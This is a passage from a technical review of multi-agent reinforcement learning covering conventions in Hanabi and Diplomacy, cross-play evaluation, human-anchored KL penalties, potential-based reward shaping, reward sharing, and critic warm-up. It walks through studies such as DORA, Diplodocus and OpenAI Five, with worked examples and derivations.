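A policy trained this way plays quite randomly, so the researchers make it greedy after training, so that it always takes its most probable action. They tested the method in Hanabi, where players see each other's cards but not their own and have a limited supply of hints. The maximum score is 25. They also varied a setting between 0 and 1, where lower values make the advantage depend more on the critic. The table shows some of the two-player results, with four training runs per row.

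| Entropy bonus | Advantage setting | Self-play | Cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 24.18 | 22.78 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 24.47 | 24.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 24.51 | 16.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 24.43 | 7.94 |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 24.35 | 24.32 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 14.99 | 14.99 |

The three versions with a bonus of 0.05 are almost equally good in self-play, but their cross-play scores range from 7.94 to 24.48. Forkel and colleagues attribute the low scores to the critic. If it overrates one of two equivalent conventions by chance, the policy adopts that one, and the critic in another run may overrate the other. With only four runs per row, the two lowest cross-play scores are very uncertain. The high score is more reliable, since four new runs with the same settings reached 24.45. The best earlier result was 24.30, from a more specialised method.

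The method would fail in the lever game. A large bonus leaves the nine equal levers with the same probability, each slightly more likely than the tenth. The greedy policy then chooses among the nine at random and scores 0.11. Forkel and colleagues give a similar example with two actions worth 3 and one worth 2. Their method scores 1.5, while the best policy without an arbitrary convention scores 2. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the bonus was so large that the policies could hardly learn.

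### Human conventions in Hanabi

Programs that work well with each other may still misunderstand people. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured how much Hanabi players read into hints beyond their literal content. For each card played, the researchers calculated the probability that the play would fail, given only what the hints and visible cards strictly imply. Players who share conventions fail less often than this calculation predicts, and the difference, in percentage points, is the convention gap.

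They compared human games with those of agents trained by off-belief learning, which produces a series of increasingly sophisticated agents. The first level learns to take past actions literally, and each later level can read more into them. The gap was 1.6 points at level 1, 21.7 at level 5 and 26.2 for people. Much of the remaining difference came from indirect hints, where a player acts on one card right after a partner gave a hint about another. When an indirect hint named a colour, the gap was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5. An agent would therefore miss much of what a human partner meant by such a hint.

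The gap doesn't measure skill, since level 5 averaged 24.16 points per game and the people averaged 18.52. Conventions may not explain all of it either, because a partner who simply gives hints about playable cards also produces a gap. The human games came from an online community that publishes and teaches its own system of hints, so people outside it may play differently.

### How much cross-play tests reveal

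Most researchers measure cross-play only between training runs that differ in random seed, but two real systems would also differ in their code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* tests whether this matters, using 22 implementations of Other-Play in Yokai with eight runs each. The implementations differed in details such as the type of network, the learning-rate schedule and the discount factor. The study excluded half of them because they played too poorly even in self-play. Among the other 11, cross-play scores averaged 4.89 within an implementation and 4.85 between implementations, a difference well within the margin of error.

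Testing between seeds was therefore good enough in this case, but the study covers one game and one method, and the same team wrote all the implementations. Other-Play is also designed to make policies independent of arbitrary choices, so ordinary self-play, which lacks this protection, might be more sensitive to differences in code.

Cross-play between seeds also reveals little if all the runs learn the same habits. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, report that self-play runs often collapse onto a few conventions. In one task, two agents have to meet at one of four equally good landmarks. They trained five groups of four policies, and the groups covered an average of 2.8 of the four landmarks. In one group, all four policies preferred the same landmark.

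These numbers are consistent with each policy picking a landmark at random, so they aren't evidence of a collapse. With random picks, a group of four would cover 4 × (1 − 0.75⁴) ≈ 2.7 landmarks on average, and there would be about an 8% chance that at least one of the five groups agreed completely. Across all 20 policies, two chosen at random prefer the same landmark 24% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. As in the lever game, each run settles on its own convention, and separate runs usually fail to match.

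The evidence is stronger in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup. All 20 self-play pairs spent most of their recorded actions fetching onions or putting them in the pot, and serving made up 0% of the actions in every pair. None of the pairs had learned to finish the task, so this shared habit may reflect too little training more than a convention.

The habit still hurt agents trained with these policies as partners. They scored zero with two unfamiliar partners that serve soup but never fetch onions, because they had never needed to fetch onions. Teiletche and colleagues therefore had a language model describe varied styles of play and write a program for each. Agents trained with these programs averaged 121 points with four unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, compared with 63 for agents trained with self-play policies, though results varied widely between runs.

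Some games may need few conventions. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) trained drones to chase targets and observers to spot targets for them, giving each agent its own network. The average team reward was 125 when all the agents had trained together and 129 when an unfamiliar agent replaced one of them. The standard deviations were above 140, so a large loss could have gone undetected. The comparison is also weak evidence about shared policies, because the version in which all drones shared one network and all observers shared another never learned the task.

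### Diplomacy without human data

In Diplomacy, conventions matter between rivals too. If two neighbours want to attack a third player together, one has to attack and the other has to support exactly that attack. It may not matter who takes which role, but the plan fails if both attack or both offer support.

DORA, which Bakhtin and colleagues trained in 2021, learned Diplomacy entirely by self-play, with no human games. It doesn't use policy gradients. On each turn of a training game, the program does the following:

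1. One network proposes candidate sets of orders for every player.
2. A value network estimates the result of different combinations, and the program calculates an approximate equilibrium among the candidates.
3. The program tries local changes to the best candidates and adds any that would do better.
4. The players act according to the equilibrium, and both networks learn from the result.

In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA scored 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a statistical correction for luck. These players could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. Conventions matter little in a two-player zero-sum game, because neither player needs the other's help. However, an opponent trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of their games.

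The seven-player results were very different. In the table, one agent plays among six copies of another, and an even share would be 14.3%. SearchBot learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. The human-started agent began with networks trained on human games. It then trained its value network by self-play, while its candidate orders still came from the original human-trained network.

| Single agent | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-started agents |
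| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DipNet | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | 3.2% and 7.5%, between two runs | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

A single DORA got less than an even share among six human-like SearchBots, while a single SearchBot got almost nothing among six DORAs. Greater strength on DORA's part would not explain both results, because a stronger DORA should also have done well among the SearchBots.

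The two DORA runs are the clearest evidence of incompatible conventions. They used the same method and differed only in random seed, so a large difference in strength is unlikely, yet each scored far below 14.3% when it played with six copies of the other. The scores don't show whether the six copies misread the outsider's orders or were just very good at working with each other. Two runs are also too few to tell how much such scores vary.

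The agent whose training started from human data did very well among SearchBots but very badly among DORAs. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the starting point affects which equilibrium training reaches, and that some equilibria suit human-like players much better than others do.

### Penalising departures from human play

The reference penalty that can stop a policy from cycling can also preserve human conventions, if the reference imitates people. In each situation, the learner maximises

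Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π‖ρ), where KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/ρ(a)]

Here Q(a) is the expected reward for action a, π is the learner's policy, ρ is the reference, and λ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence between π and ρ. Researchers often call this anchoring.

The best policy has a simple form. Moving a little probability from action b to action a changes the objective at the rate

{Q(a) − λ log[π(a)/ρ(a)]} − {Q(b) − λ log[π(b)/ρ(b)]}

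At the maximum, no such move can help, so the expression in braces must have the same value, c, for every action. Solving for π(a) gives ρ(a) exp[(Q(a) − c)/λ]. Since c only makes the probabilities add up to one,

π(a) ∝ ρ(a) exp[Q(a)/λ]

The learner therefore starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the action's reward. When λ is large, the factors are all close to one and the policy stays near the reference. As λ shrinks, the probability concentrates on the action with the highest reward among those the reference uses.

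In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, suppose the reference cooperates with probability 0.9. Against a copy that cooperates with probability p, defecting earns 1 + p more than cooperating. The formula then requires

p/(1 − p) = 9 exp[−(1 + p)/λ]

where 9 is the reference's odds of cooperating, 0.9 to 0.1. The left side rises with p and the right side falls, so each λ has exactly one solution.

| λ | Probability of cooperating | Average score |
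| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 0.90 | 2.89 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 2.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 1.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.14 |

The penalty limits how far the update can push the policy towards defection, but it doesn't make cooperation profitable, and the copies never cooperate more than the reference does. If every payoff were ten times as large, λ would also have to be ten times as large to have the same effect.

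When players' interests agree, the reference policy can determine which convention they use. Suppose people choose the leftmost of the nine equal levers 28% of the time and every other lever 8% of the time. Against a copy of this reference policy, choosing the leftmost lever earns 0.28 on average and choosing any other earns at most 0.08, so separate runs that start from the reference policy all move towards the leftmost lever. Starting from human play is enough in such a simple game, but in a long game a policy can drift away from its starting point. The penalty acts at every update, so it continues to limit that drift throughout training.

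### Anchored agents in a tournament with people

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues added this penalty to DORA's training method to produce Diplodocus. The program calculates the equilibrium for each turn in many small iterations. In each one, a player's policy is

π(a) ∝ exp{[Q(a) + λ log ρ(a)]/(κ + λ)}

where Q(a) is the action's average reward over the earlier iterations. The temperature κ shrinks as the iterations continue, and at κ = 0 the formula becomes the one derived above.

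People differ in how closely they follow typical play, so the program draws each player's λ at random. During matches, Diplodocus usually models every player with a λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 but chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001. At λ = 0.1, a gain of 0.01 in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes a set of orders only about 10% more likely relative to the reference. At λ = 0.0001, the same gain outweighs almost any human preference. Diplodocus therefore models the other players as somewhat human but mostly plays for its own score. On the first turn it uses higher values of λ, which makes its openings more varied and more human.

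Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. They were trained with different values of λ, and the lower value was 0.01 for Diplodocus-High and 0.0001 for Diplodocus-Low. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The table also gives the scores from games against a mixed group of programs.

| Agent | Use of human data | Score among programs | Score among six people |
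| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout training | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty throughout training | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | Best response to an imitation policy | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | Not tested |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

The two versions ranked first and third by Elo rating, which accounts for opponents' strength, among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA ranked 32nd, although its two-player version had beaten top human players. Three expert players judged the programs' play without knowing which was which, and each said they would most like to cooperate with a Diplodocus agent.

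The tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people or BRBot, because the standard error of its scores was four percentage points. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. But DORA's deficit is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

DNVI is the most useful comparison for judging the penalty because it started from human-trained networks but had no penalty. It scored about half as much as Diplodocus in games among programs. In another experiment, Bakhtin and colleagues gave all agents the same search during play, so only the trained networks differed. As training went on, DNVI and DORA became worse at predicting human orders, while Diplodocus-High still predicted them well and improved its score against six human-like programs. Starting from human-trained networks was therefore not enough on its own to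 keep DNVI from drifting away from human play.

### Anchored driving and its costs

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) combines anchoring with the pooled update. In its system, NOMAD, one policy drives every car. The policy first learns to imitate human drivers in Boston, then trains by self-play on maps of Singapore, without any human driving data from there. Each car receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. Training also penalizes the policy for departing from the Boston imitation policy.

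This penalty uses the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(ρ‖π), which is especially large when the learner gives very little probability to actions that are likely under the human-like policy. This changes the formula for the best policy, but λ still sets how strongly the penalty keeps the learner close to the human-like policy. The table shows the results in Singapore. Success is the share of cars that reach their goals, and realism measures how closely the cars' movements match recorded human driving there.

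| Policy | Success | Realism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 42% | 0.68 |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers | 55% | 0.70 |
| Self-play from scratch, no penalty | About 99% | 0.65–0.70 |
| Anchored self-play | 87–94% | 0.76–0.77 |

Anchoring made the driving more human-like but lowered the success rate by at least five percentage points. The comparison with self-play from scratch changes both the starting point and the penalty, so it doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. But Wang and colleagues also varied λ alone, and a stronger penalty again made the driving more realistic but lowered success, because it held the policy to habits from Boston that didn't suit the new roads. Even with the penalty they chose, speed and acceleration became less human-like during training, while the cars became much better at staying on the road.

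Unlike DORA's policies, NOMAD's worked as well with policies from other runs as with their own copies. Wang and colleagues trained the system five times and paired the runs in every combination. At all 19 checkpoints they tested in Singapore, the success rates in cross-play and self-play were within 0.3 percentage points of each other. At the most successful checkpoint, both were 94.3%.

They credit the shared human anchor for this, but they don't report cross-play for policies trained without it, so the cause is uncertain. The task may also give conventions few chances to clash, since the median test scene had only three vehicles and the map already indicates the direction of each lane. Repeating the experiment without the penalty and in heavier traffic would show whether the anchor is responsible.

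Cross-play also tests only how well the runs work with each other. When Wang and colleagues replaced the other cars with recordings of human drivers, the policy succeeded less often. They suggest that it had adapted to other cars giving way in return, as its copies did. But a recorded car can't react to anyone, so even a human driver would find it harder to avoid, and this may explain part of the drop.

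## Reward shaping and reward sharing

A penalty for departing from human play limits drift, but the game still rewards the same actions. Designers can also change the rewards themselves. Reward shaping rewards a player early for progress towards its own goal, for example with a point for each supply centre it captures in Diplomacy, and is meant to make that goal easier to learn. Reward sharing rewards a player when another player does well, deliberately replacing the original goal with a less selfish one.

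### Shaping that preserves the goal

Careless shaping can teach a policy to collect the extra reward instead of reaching the goal. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for riding towards the target but didn't penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the program circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward on part of every lap.

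Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every position s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the position is. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If the bicycle's potential is minus its distance from the target and γ is 1, riding 10 metres closer earns 10 and riding 10 metres away costs 10, so a full circle earns nothing. For a single learner, this kind of shaping leaves every optimal policy optimal. Ng and his co-authors also showed that no other form guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the environment.

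The guarantee depends on what happens at the end of an episode. Each position's potential enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so almost everything cancels. For an episode of N steps, Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The player can't influence the potential of the starting position, s₀, but it can influence where the episode ends. In Grześ's example, one final position gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With γ close to 1, the player prefers the second. The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit.

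### Shaping with several learners

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the result to games. If the other players' policies stay fixed, potential-based shaping changes all of a player's possible returns by the same amount, so the player's best responses stay the same, and so do the game's Nash equilibria. Grześ points out that this proof, too, needs the potential to be zero at the end of each episode, and that shaping can otherwise create new equilibria.

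Shaping can still influence which equilibrium the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with two Q-learners in a small game. The first player chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky branch, the players earn 10 if they then choose the same one of two moves, and lose 10 if they don't. Each version ran 100 times:

| Extra reward | What the players learned |
| --- | --- |
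| None | Coordinated for 10 in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favours coordination | Coordinated for 10 every time |
| Potential that favours mismatched moves | Took the safe 9 |
| Fixed bonuses for entering the risky branch and for mismatched moves | Mismatched moves |

The misleading potential made the players miss the best equilibrium, but they still reached an equilibrium of the original game. The fixed bonuses led them to an outcome that was not an equilibrium of that game. The bonuses were 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for a mismatch, so a mismatch was worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 and coordination only 20.

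These results suggest that shaping is of limited use in the prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated game, where cooperation can be an equilibrium, a good potential might help learners find it. Devlin and Kudenko cite an earlier dilemma experiment in which one shaped learner led an unshaped partner to a higher average reward. In the one-shot game, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and no potential can change that.

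Potential-based shaping probably influences a policy-gradient learner less than it influences Q-learning. If the potential is zero at the end of the game, shaping lowers the return from step t onwards by Φ(sₜ), whichever action the player takes at that step. The potential therefore acts as a baseline, which can reduce noise but doesn't change the average update. In Q-learning, as Wiewiora (2003) proved, shaping has the same effect as starting the value estimates at the potential, and those estimates affect what the learner tries early on. A policy-gradient method that relies on a critic is similarly sensitive to shaping until the critic has adapted to the shaped rewards.

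### DipNet's points for supply centres

*No Press Diplomacy* defines DipNet's reward as the average of two parts. The first gives a power +1 for every supply centre it gains and −1 for every centre it loses, counted after each phase of the game. The second is given at the end of the game. A solo winner gets 34 points, and in a draw the powers divide 34 points in proportion to their centres.

The first part looks like potential-based shaping, with the number of centres a power holds as its potential. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the power's final number of centres minus its starting number. But the potential isn't zero at the end, so a power keeps the points for the centres it still holds, and the shaping changes the objective. For example, a power that grows from 3 centres to 10 while another power wins outright gets (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, whereas it would get 0 from the final reward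 alone.

This can reverse a power's preferences. If the powers own all 34 centres between them when they draw, each one's final reward equals its number of centres. Compare two results for a power that started with 3:

| Result | Final reward alone | DipNet's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draw with 4 centres | 4 | (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 |
| Defeat with 10 centres | 0 | (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 |

DipNet's reward makes defeat better than a draw whenever defeat leaves the power with more than twice as many centres as a draw would. This matters for cooperation because Diplomacy players often join forces to stop a leader from winning. A power that sends units to block the leader may have to give up captures elsewhere, and DipNet's reward can make those captures worth more than the draw.

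A simple correction would be to deduct one point at the end of the game for every centre a power still holds. The first part would then add up to minus the starting number of centres, whatever the power did. With a discount factor γ below 1, the program would also have to multiply the new number of centres by γ at each step. Otherwise, every centre would earn an extra 1 − γ for each step that a power holds it, which favours early captures.

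The effect on support orders is harder to predict. Supporting a rival's capture brings no immediate reward, while taking one of the rival's centres immediately gives +1, so the policy can learn the value of an attack much sooner than the value of an alliance. But if the rival soon supports the player in return, the player's own capture is also rewarded immediately, which makes the alliance easier to learn than it would be from the final result alone. Repeating DipNet's training with the end-of-game deduction and counting effective supports would show how much the change of objective contributed.

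### Paying for a partner's success

Reward sharing can make cooperation worthwhile even in the one-shot dilemma. Each seat receives its own payoff plus w times its partner's, so w = 0 is the ordinary game and w = 1 gives both seats the sum of the payoffs.

When two copies both cooperate with probability p, the own-reward slope is still −(1 + p), and the effect of one copy's cooperation on the other's payoff is 4 − p. The pooled update therefore follows the slope

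−(1 + p) + w(4 − p) = (4w − 1) − p(1 + w)

The slope is zero at p = (4w − 1)/(1 + w). When this value lies between 0 and 1, the update moves p toward it, so training settles there. The table shows where training ends and how the resulting policy does against a player that always defects.

| w | Probability of cooperating | Score with a copy | Score against a defector | Defector's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
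| Up to 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 2.10 | 0.57 | 2.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.56 | 0.33 | 3.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 2.86 | 0.13 | 4.50 |
| 2/3 or more | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Both thresholds follow from the payoffs. Against a defector, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, so it becomes worthwhile once w exceeds 1/4. Against a cooperator, it lowers the player's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3, so cooperation is not complete until w reaches 2/3.

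In a real network, a policy that has almost stopped cooperating may recover very slowly even after w rises above 1/4, so it is safer to introduce reward sharing before cooperation decays.

In Diplomacy, agents would learn nothing about alliances if all seven powers shared rewards equally. The final rewards always add up to 34, so each power would get about 4.9 however the game ended. To encourage an alliance, the designer has to share rewards among only some of the powers, such as two neighbours. But that fixes the alliances in advance, while human players form and break them during the game.

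### Team spirit in Dota 2

OpenAI used partial reward sharing in OpenAI Five, its program for the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Copies of one network controlled all five heroes on a team, and each copy received an input identifying its hero (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). In 80% of the training games, the latest version played against itself.

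A reward given only for winning would come after about 20,000 steps, so Berner and colleagues also rewarded events such as collecting resources. They call these extra rewards important for successful training. They subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's own, so the two teams couldn't both score well by peacefully gathering resources.

OpenAI called the weight on the team's reward "team spirit", τ. Each hero received

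(1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward

OpenAI raised τ as training went on. At a low τ, a hero gets clear feedback on its own actions, because its teammates' successes and mistakes hardly affect its reward. A high τ gives the hero a reason to give up gold, or even die, when that helps the team more. If the two players in the dilemma used the same formula, a partner's payoff would count τ/(2 − τ) times as much as a player's own. Some cooperation would survive above τ = 0.4, and cooperation would be complete at τ = 0.8.

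OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 and won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. These results show that the training as a whole worked, but not how much team spirit contributed. Berner and colleagues say they settled many details, including some large ones, without fully testing what each one added.

Dota 2 is also an easier case for reward sharing than Diplomacy, because teammates win or lose together and a fully shared reward is therefore closer to the actual goal than individual rewards are. Raising τ mainly removes the selfishness that the individual rewards introduce, so the Dota 2 results don't show how well sharing works between players who are rivals under the rules.

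### Shaping that fades out

Another way to limit the side effects of shaping is to phase it out during training. Carroll, Shah and colleagues did this in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Both cooks receive a reward of 20 for each soup delivered, but an untrained policy rarely completes all the tasks this requires. So they added rewards for putting an onion in the pot, picking up a dish while soup was cooking, and putting the soup in the dish. They reduced these rewards linearly to zero over the first 2.5 million steps of self-play, or 3.5 million in one of the five kitchens.

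Once the shaping ends, the policy is trained only on the game's own reward, so the extra rewards can no longer pull it away from the goal. But it may keep a habit it learned earlier if that habit is part of an equilibrium. Fading out the shaping also doesn't make the policy's conventions easier to follow for partners it didn't train with. The Overcooked agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a model trained on human games.

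Because the reward for soup was shared, an agent could benefit without learning to play well. This happened in most kitchens when Carroll and colleagues trained an agent from the start with a competent imitation of a human player, which earned the reward for both. They solved the problem by starting with self-play and gradually replacing the agent's copy of itself with the imitation. The problem didn't arise in a kitchen where neither cook could deliver soup alone.

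Fading out a shaping reward makes sense because the designer ultimately wants the policy to pursue the original goal. In a dilemma, however, the original goal favours defection, so if reward sharing is faded out and w returns to zero, the slope becomes −(1 + p) again and cooperation starts to decay.

### When a shared reward is not enough

Sharing rewards makes helping worthwhile, but the policy still has to learn that its action helped. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) studies this problem on a small grid with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent gets another 1 once both doors are open. After using the key, an agent therefore has to drop it for the other, and the paper calls the dropped key a hidden gift. The agent loses nothing by dropping it, so there is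 no dilemma. But each agent sees only the squares right around it, and the one that finds the key can't tell whether the other has already used it.

Agents trained with each of the nine learning algorithms tested opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. When each agent's input included its own last action, agents trained with an ordinary policy gradient and a critic often opened both doors, although their success varied widely. Three more specialised algorithms still failed.

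Malenfant and Richards then changed the rewards of the successful policy-gradient agents:

| Reward | Effect on opening both doors |
| --- | --- |
| Individual reward only | Never learned |
| Collective reward only | Much less frequent |
| Both, plus a bonus for dropping the key after using it | Learned faster |
| Both, plus a penalty for holding the key after using it | Agents seemed to avoid the key |

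The collective reward alone probably did poorly because an agent gets no reward for finding the key and opening its door until the other agent can do the same. The individual reward shapes these first steps, and the collective reward then rewards the agent for passing the key on. Malenfant and Richards attribute the difficulty to credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action led to a reward. Dropping the key is rewarded only later, and only if the other agent has learned to use it.

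The penalty probably failed because it made opening a door risky. Holding the key for one or two steps afterwards cancels the 0.5 the agent has just earned, and the agent can avoid the loss by never picking up the key. The bonus worked better because the designers knew which action would help. In Diplomacy, nobody can list the helpful supports in advance, and a bonus for every support given to a rival would also reward supports that make no difference. DipNet already gave more of these ineffective supports after self-play.

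The experiment shows that learning can fail even when every agent would benefit from cooperation, but it covers only one small task, so it doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere. DipNet's effective supports may have declined for a similar reason, since a support order also helps only later, and only if another player does its part.

### Cooperation that others can exploit

Reward sharing helps copies of a policy keep cooperating with each other, but it can leave the policy open to exploitation by other players. When w is at least 2/3, the copies in the dilemma always cooperate, so an outsider who always defects earns 5 per round while they earn nothing. Piche and colleagues' language models were exploited in the same way after training on summed rewards. A lower weight reduces the loss, but the policy still doesn't learn to punish defection. At w = 0.5, a defector earns 3.67 per round,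 more than the 2.56 that each copy earns when playing another copy.

In the repeated game, a small weight might support cooperation without making it unconditional. Let r again be the partner's reciprocity. Defecting once against a cooperator still gains a player 2 now and costs it 3γr on average in the next round, but it also costs the partner 3 now and gains the partner 2γr later. With reward sharing, defecting therefore pays only if

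2 − 3w > γr(3 − 2w)

With γ = 0.9, reciprocity has to be at least 0.74 to deter defection when w = 0, but only 0.60 when w = 0.2. Defecting against a defector is also still worthwhile at w = 0.2, because the player gains 1 and the partner's loss of 4 counts as only 0.8. Above w = 1/4, the partner's weighted loss exceeds the player's gain in the current round, so the update starts to discourage punishing a defector unless punishment brings a later benefit. Piche and colleagues compared only separate and fully summed rewards, so their results don't show whether language models would learn to reciprocate at weights in between.

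## Training the value function first

Self-play often starts with a policy already trained on human data, but its critic, the network that predicts future reward, may start from random weights. The critic's inaccurate predictions then make the policy's feedback misleading, and the first updates can undo part of what the policy learned. Value pre-training, or critic warm-up, trains the critic before the first policy update. It aims only to make the advantages more accurate and does not change the rewards.

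### How an untrained critic reverses an update

Suppose a power in Diplomacy gives a useful support order. The order earns nothing immediately, but it raises the power's expected future reward from 4.0 to 4.5. Without discounting, its true advantage is +0.5. The simplest estimate looks one step ahead:

advantage = reward + V(next position) − V(current position)

An accurate critic gives 0 + 4.5 − 4.0 = +0.5. An untrained critic might predict 0.2 for the current position and −0.3 for the next one, which gives 0 − 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5. The update then makes a good order less likely.

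In this formula, V(current position) is a baseline, and an error in it only adds noise to the update. V(next position) estimates how the rest of the game will turn out, and an error in it also biases the update. Using this estimate in place of the actual outcome is called bootstrapping.

Suppose the power is equally likely to choose the support order or another order. The other order lowers the power's expected reward to 3.5, and the untrained critic predicts 0.1 after it. Each time an order is sampled, half of its advantage is added to the network's preference for support if the order was support, and subtracted if it was the other order.

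| Advantage estimate | Support | Other order | Push when support is sampled | Push when the other is sampled | Average push towards support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate critic | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Actual return minus untrained baseline | +4.3 | +3.3 | +2.15 | −1.65 | +0.25 |
| One step ahead with untrained critic | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.25 | +0.05 | −0.10 |

Playing more games averages out the swings in the second row. It doesn't help in the third, because the critic makes the same wrong predictions every time.

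Many algorithms mix the two approaches. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combine estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Each δ is the reward plus a potential-based shaping term, with the critic's prediction as the potential. At λ = 1, all the predictions except V(sₜ) cancel, so even a bad critic causes no bias. At λ = 0, only the one-step estimate remains. Values in between reduce noise but add some bias from the critic's errors.

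Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced a real failure to this bias. They were training a language model to solve mathematics problems, and their critic began as a copy of a model that scores finished answers. It gave unfinished answers low scores, so its prediction rose as an answer grew. If the prediction rises by 0.01 with each token (a word or part of a word) and λ = 0.95, a token early in a long answer gets an advantage of about 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = +0.2 whether or not the answer is correct, because a result 100 tokens away has a weight of less than 1%. They found that this bias favoured early tokens, and the model's answers became shorter and worse.

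Pre-training the critic and using λ = 1 for its training targets, while keeping a lower λ for the policy, raised the score on a competition test from 5.6 to 49.0.

### The warm-up procedure

Adapted to self-play, Yuan and colleagues' procedure looks like this:

1. Freeze the starting policy and let it play complete games in every seat.
2. For each position, record the total reward that the seat went on to collect.
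3. Train the critic to predict these returns, by minimising the squared error.
4. Check its predictions on games that it has not seen.
5. Once they are good enough, start updating the policy, and keep training the critic alongside it.

Using actual returns in step 2 prevents the critic from learning from its own early mistakes. The usual check in step 4 is explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that the critic accounts for:

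explained variance = 1 − Var(G − V)/Var(G)

G is the actual return and V is the critic's prediction. A critic that predicts the same number everywhere scores 0, and one that predicted every return exactly would score 1. A negative score means the returns vary more after subtracting the critic's predictions.

Even a perfect critic rarely reaches an explained variance of 1, because it can't predict chance events or random moves, so a sensible target depends on the game. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu et al., 2026) separates the variance that comes from differences between positions from the variance that comes from what happens later. Suppose the returns have a variance of 10, with 6 from positions and 4 from later events. A perfect critic then scores 0.6. A critic whose errors have a variance of 3 scores (6 − 3)/10 = 0.3, and one whose errors have a variance of 6 scores 0, which is no better than predicting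 a constant.

Explained variance also misses constant errors. A critic whose predictions are always 3 points too high scores the same as it would without that error, so it helps to check the average error too. In games with unequal seats, researchers should calculate explained variance separately for each seat. Otherwise a critic could score well just by learning which seat usually wins, which a separate baseline for each seat already captures.

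### Evidence from single-agent training

A brief literature search found no experiment that trained the same multi-agent policy with and without value pre-training. The evidence below comes from single-agent training, where the environment doesn't change with every policy update as it does in self-play.

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter language model to carry out long tasks by typing commands into a computer. In one run, the critic started untrained. Its explained variance began at −33.6, meaning the variance of its errors was almost 35 times that of the returns, and was negative at 30 of 58 recorded steps. For another run, they first trained a critic and a policy together on one pass through an earlier set of tasks, then kept only the critic. This critic's explained variance never fell below zero and levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86.

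This is good evidence that a warmed-up critic predicts better, but weak evidence that it leads to a better policy, because the two runs also differed in their tasks, rewards and starting weights. The discount factor and λ were both 1, so the critic's errors could add noise but not bootstrapping bias.

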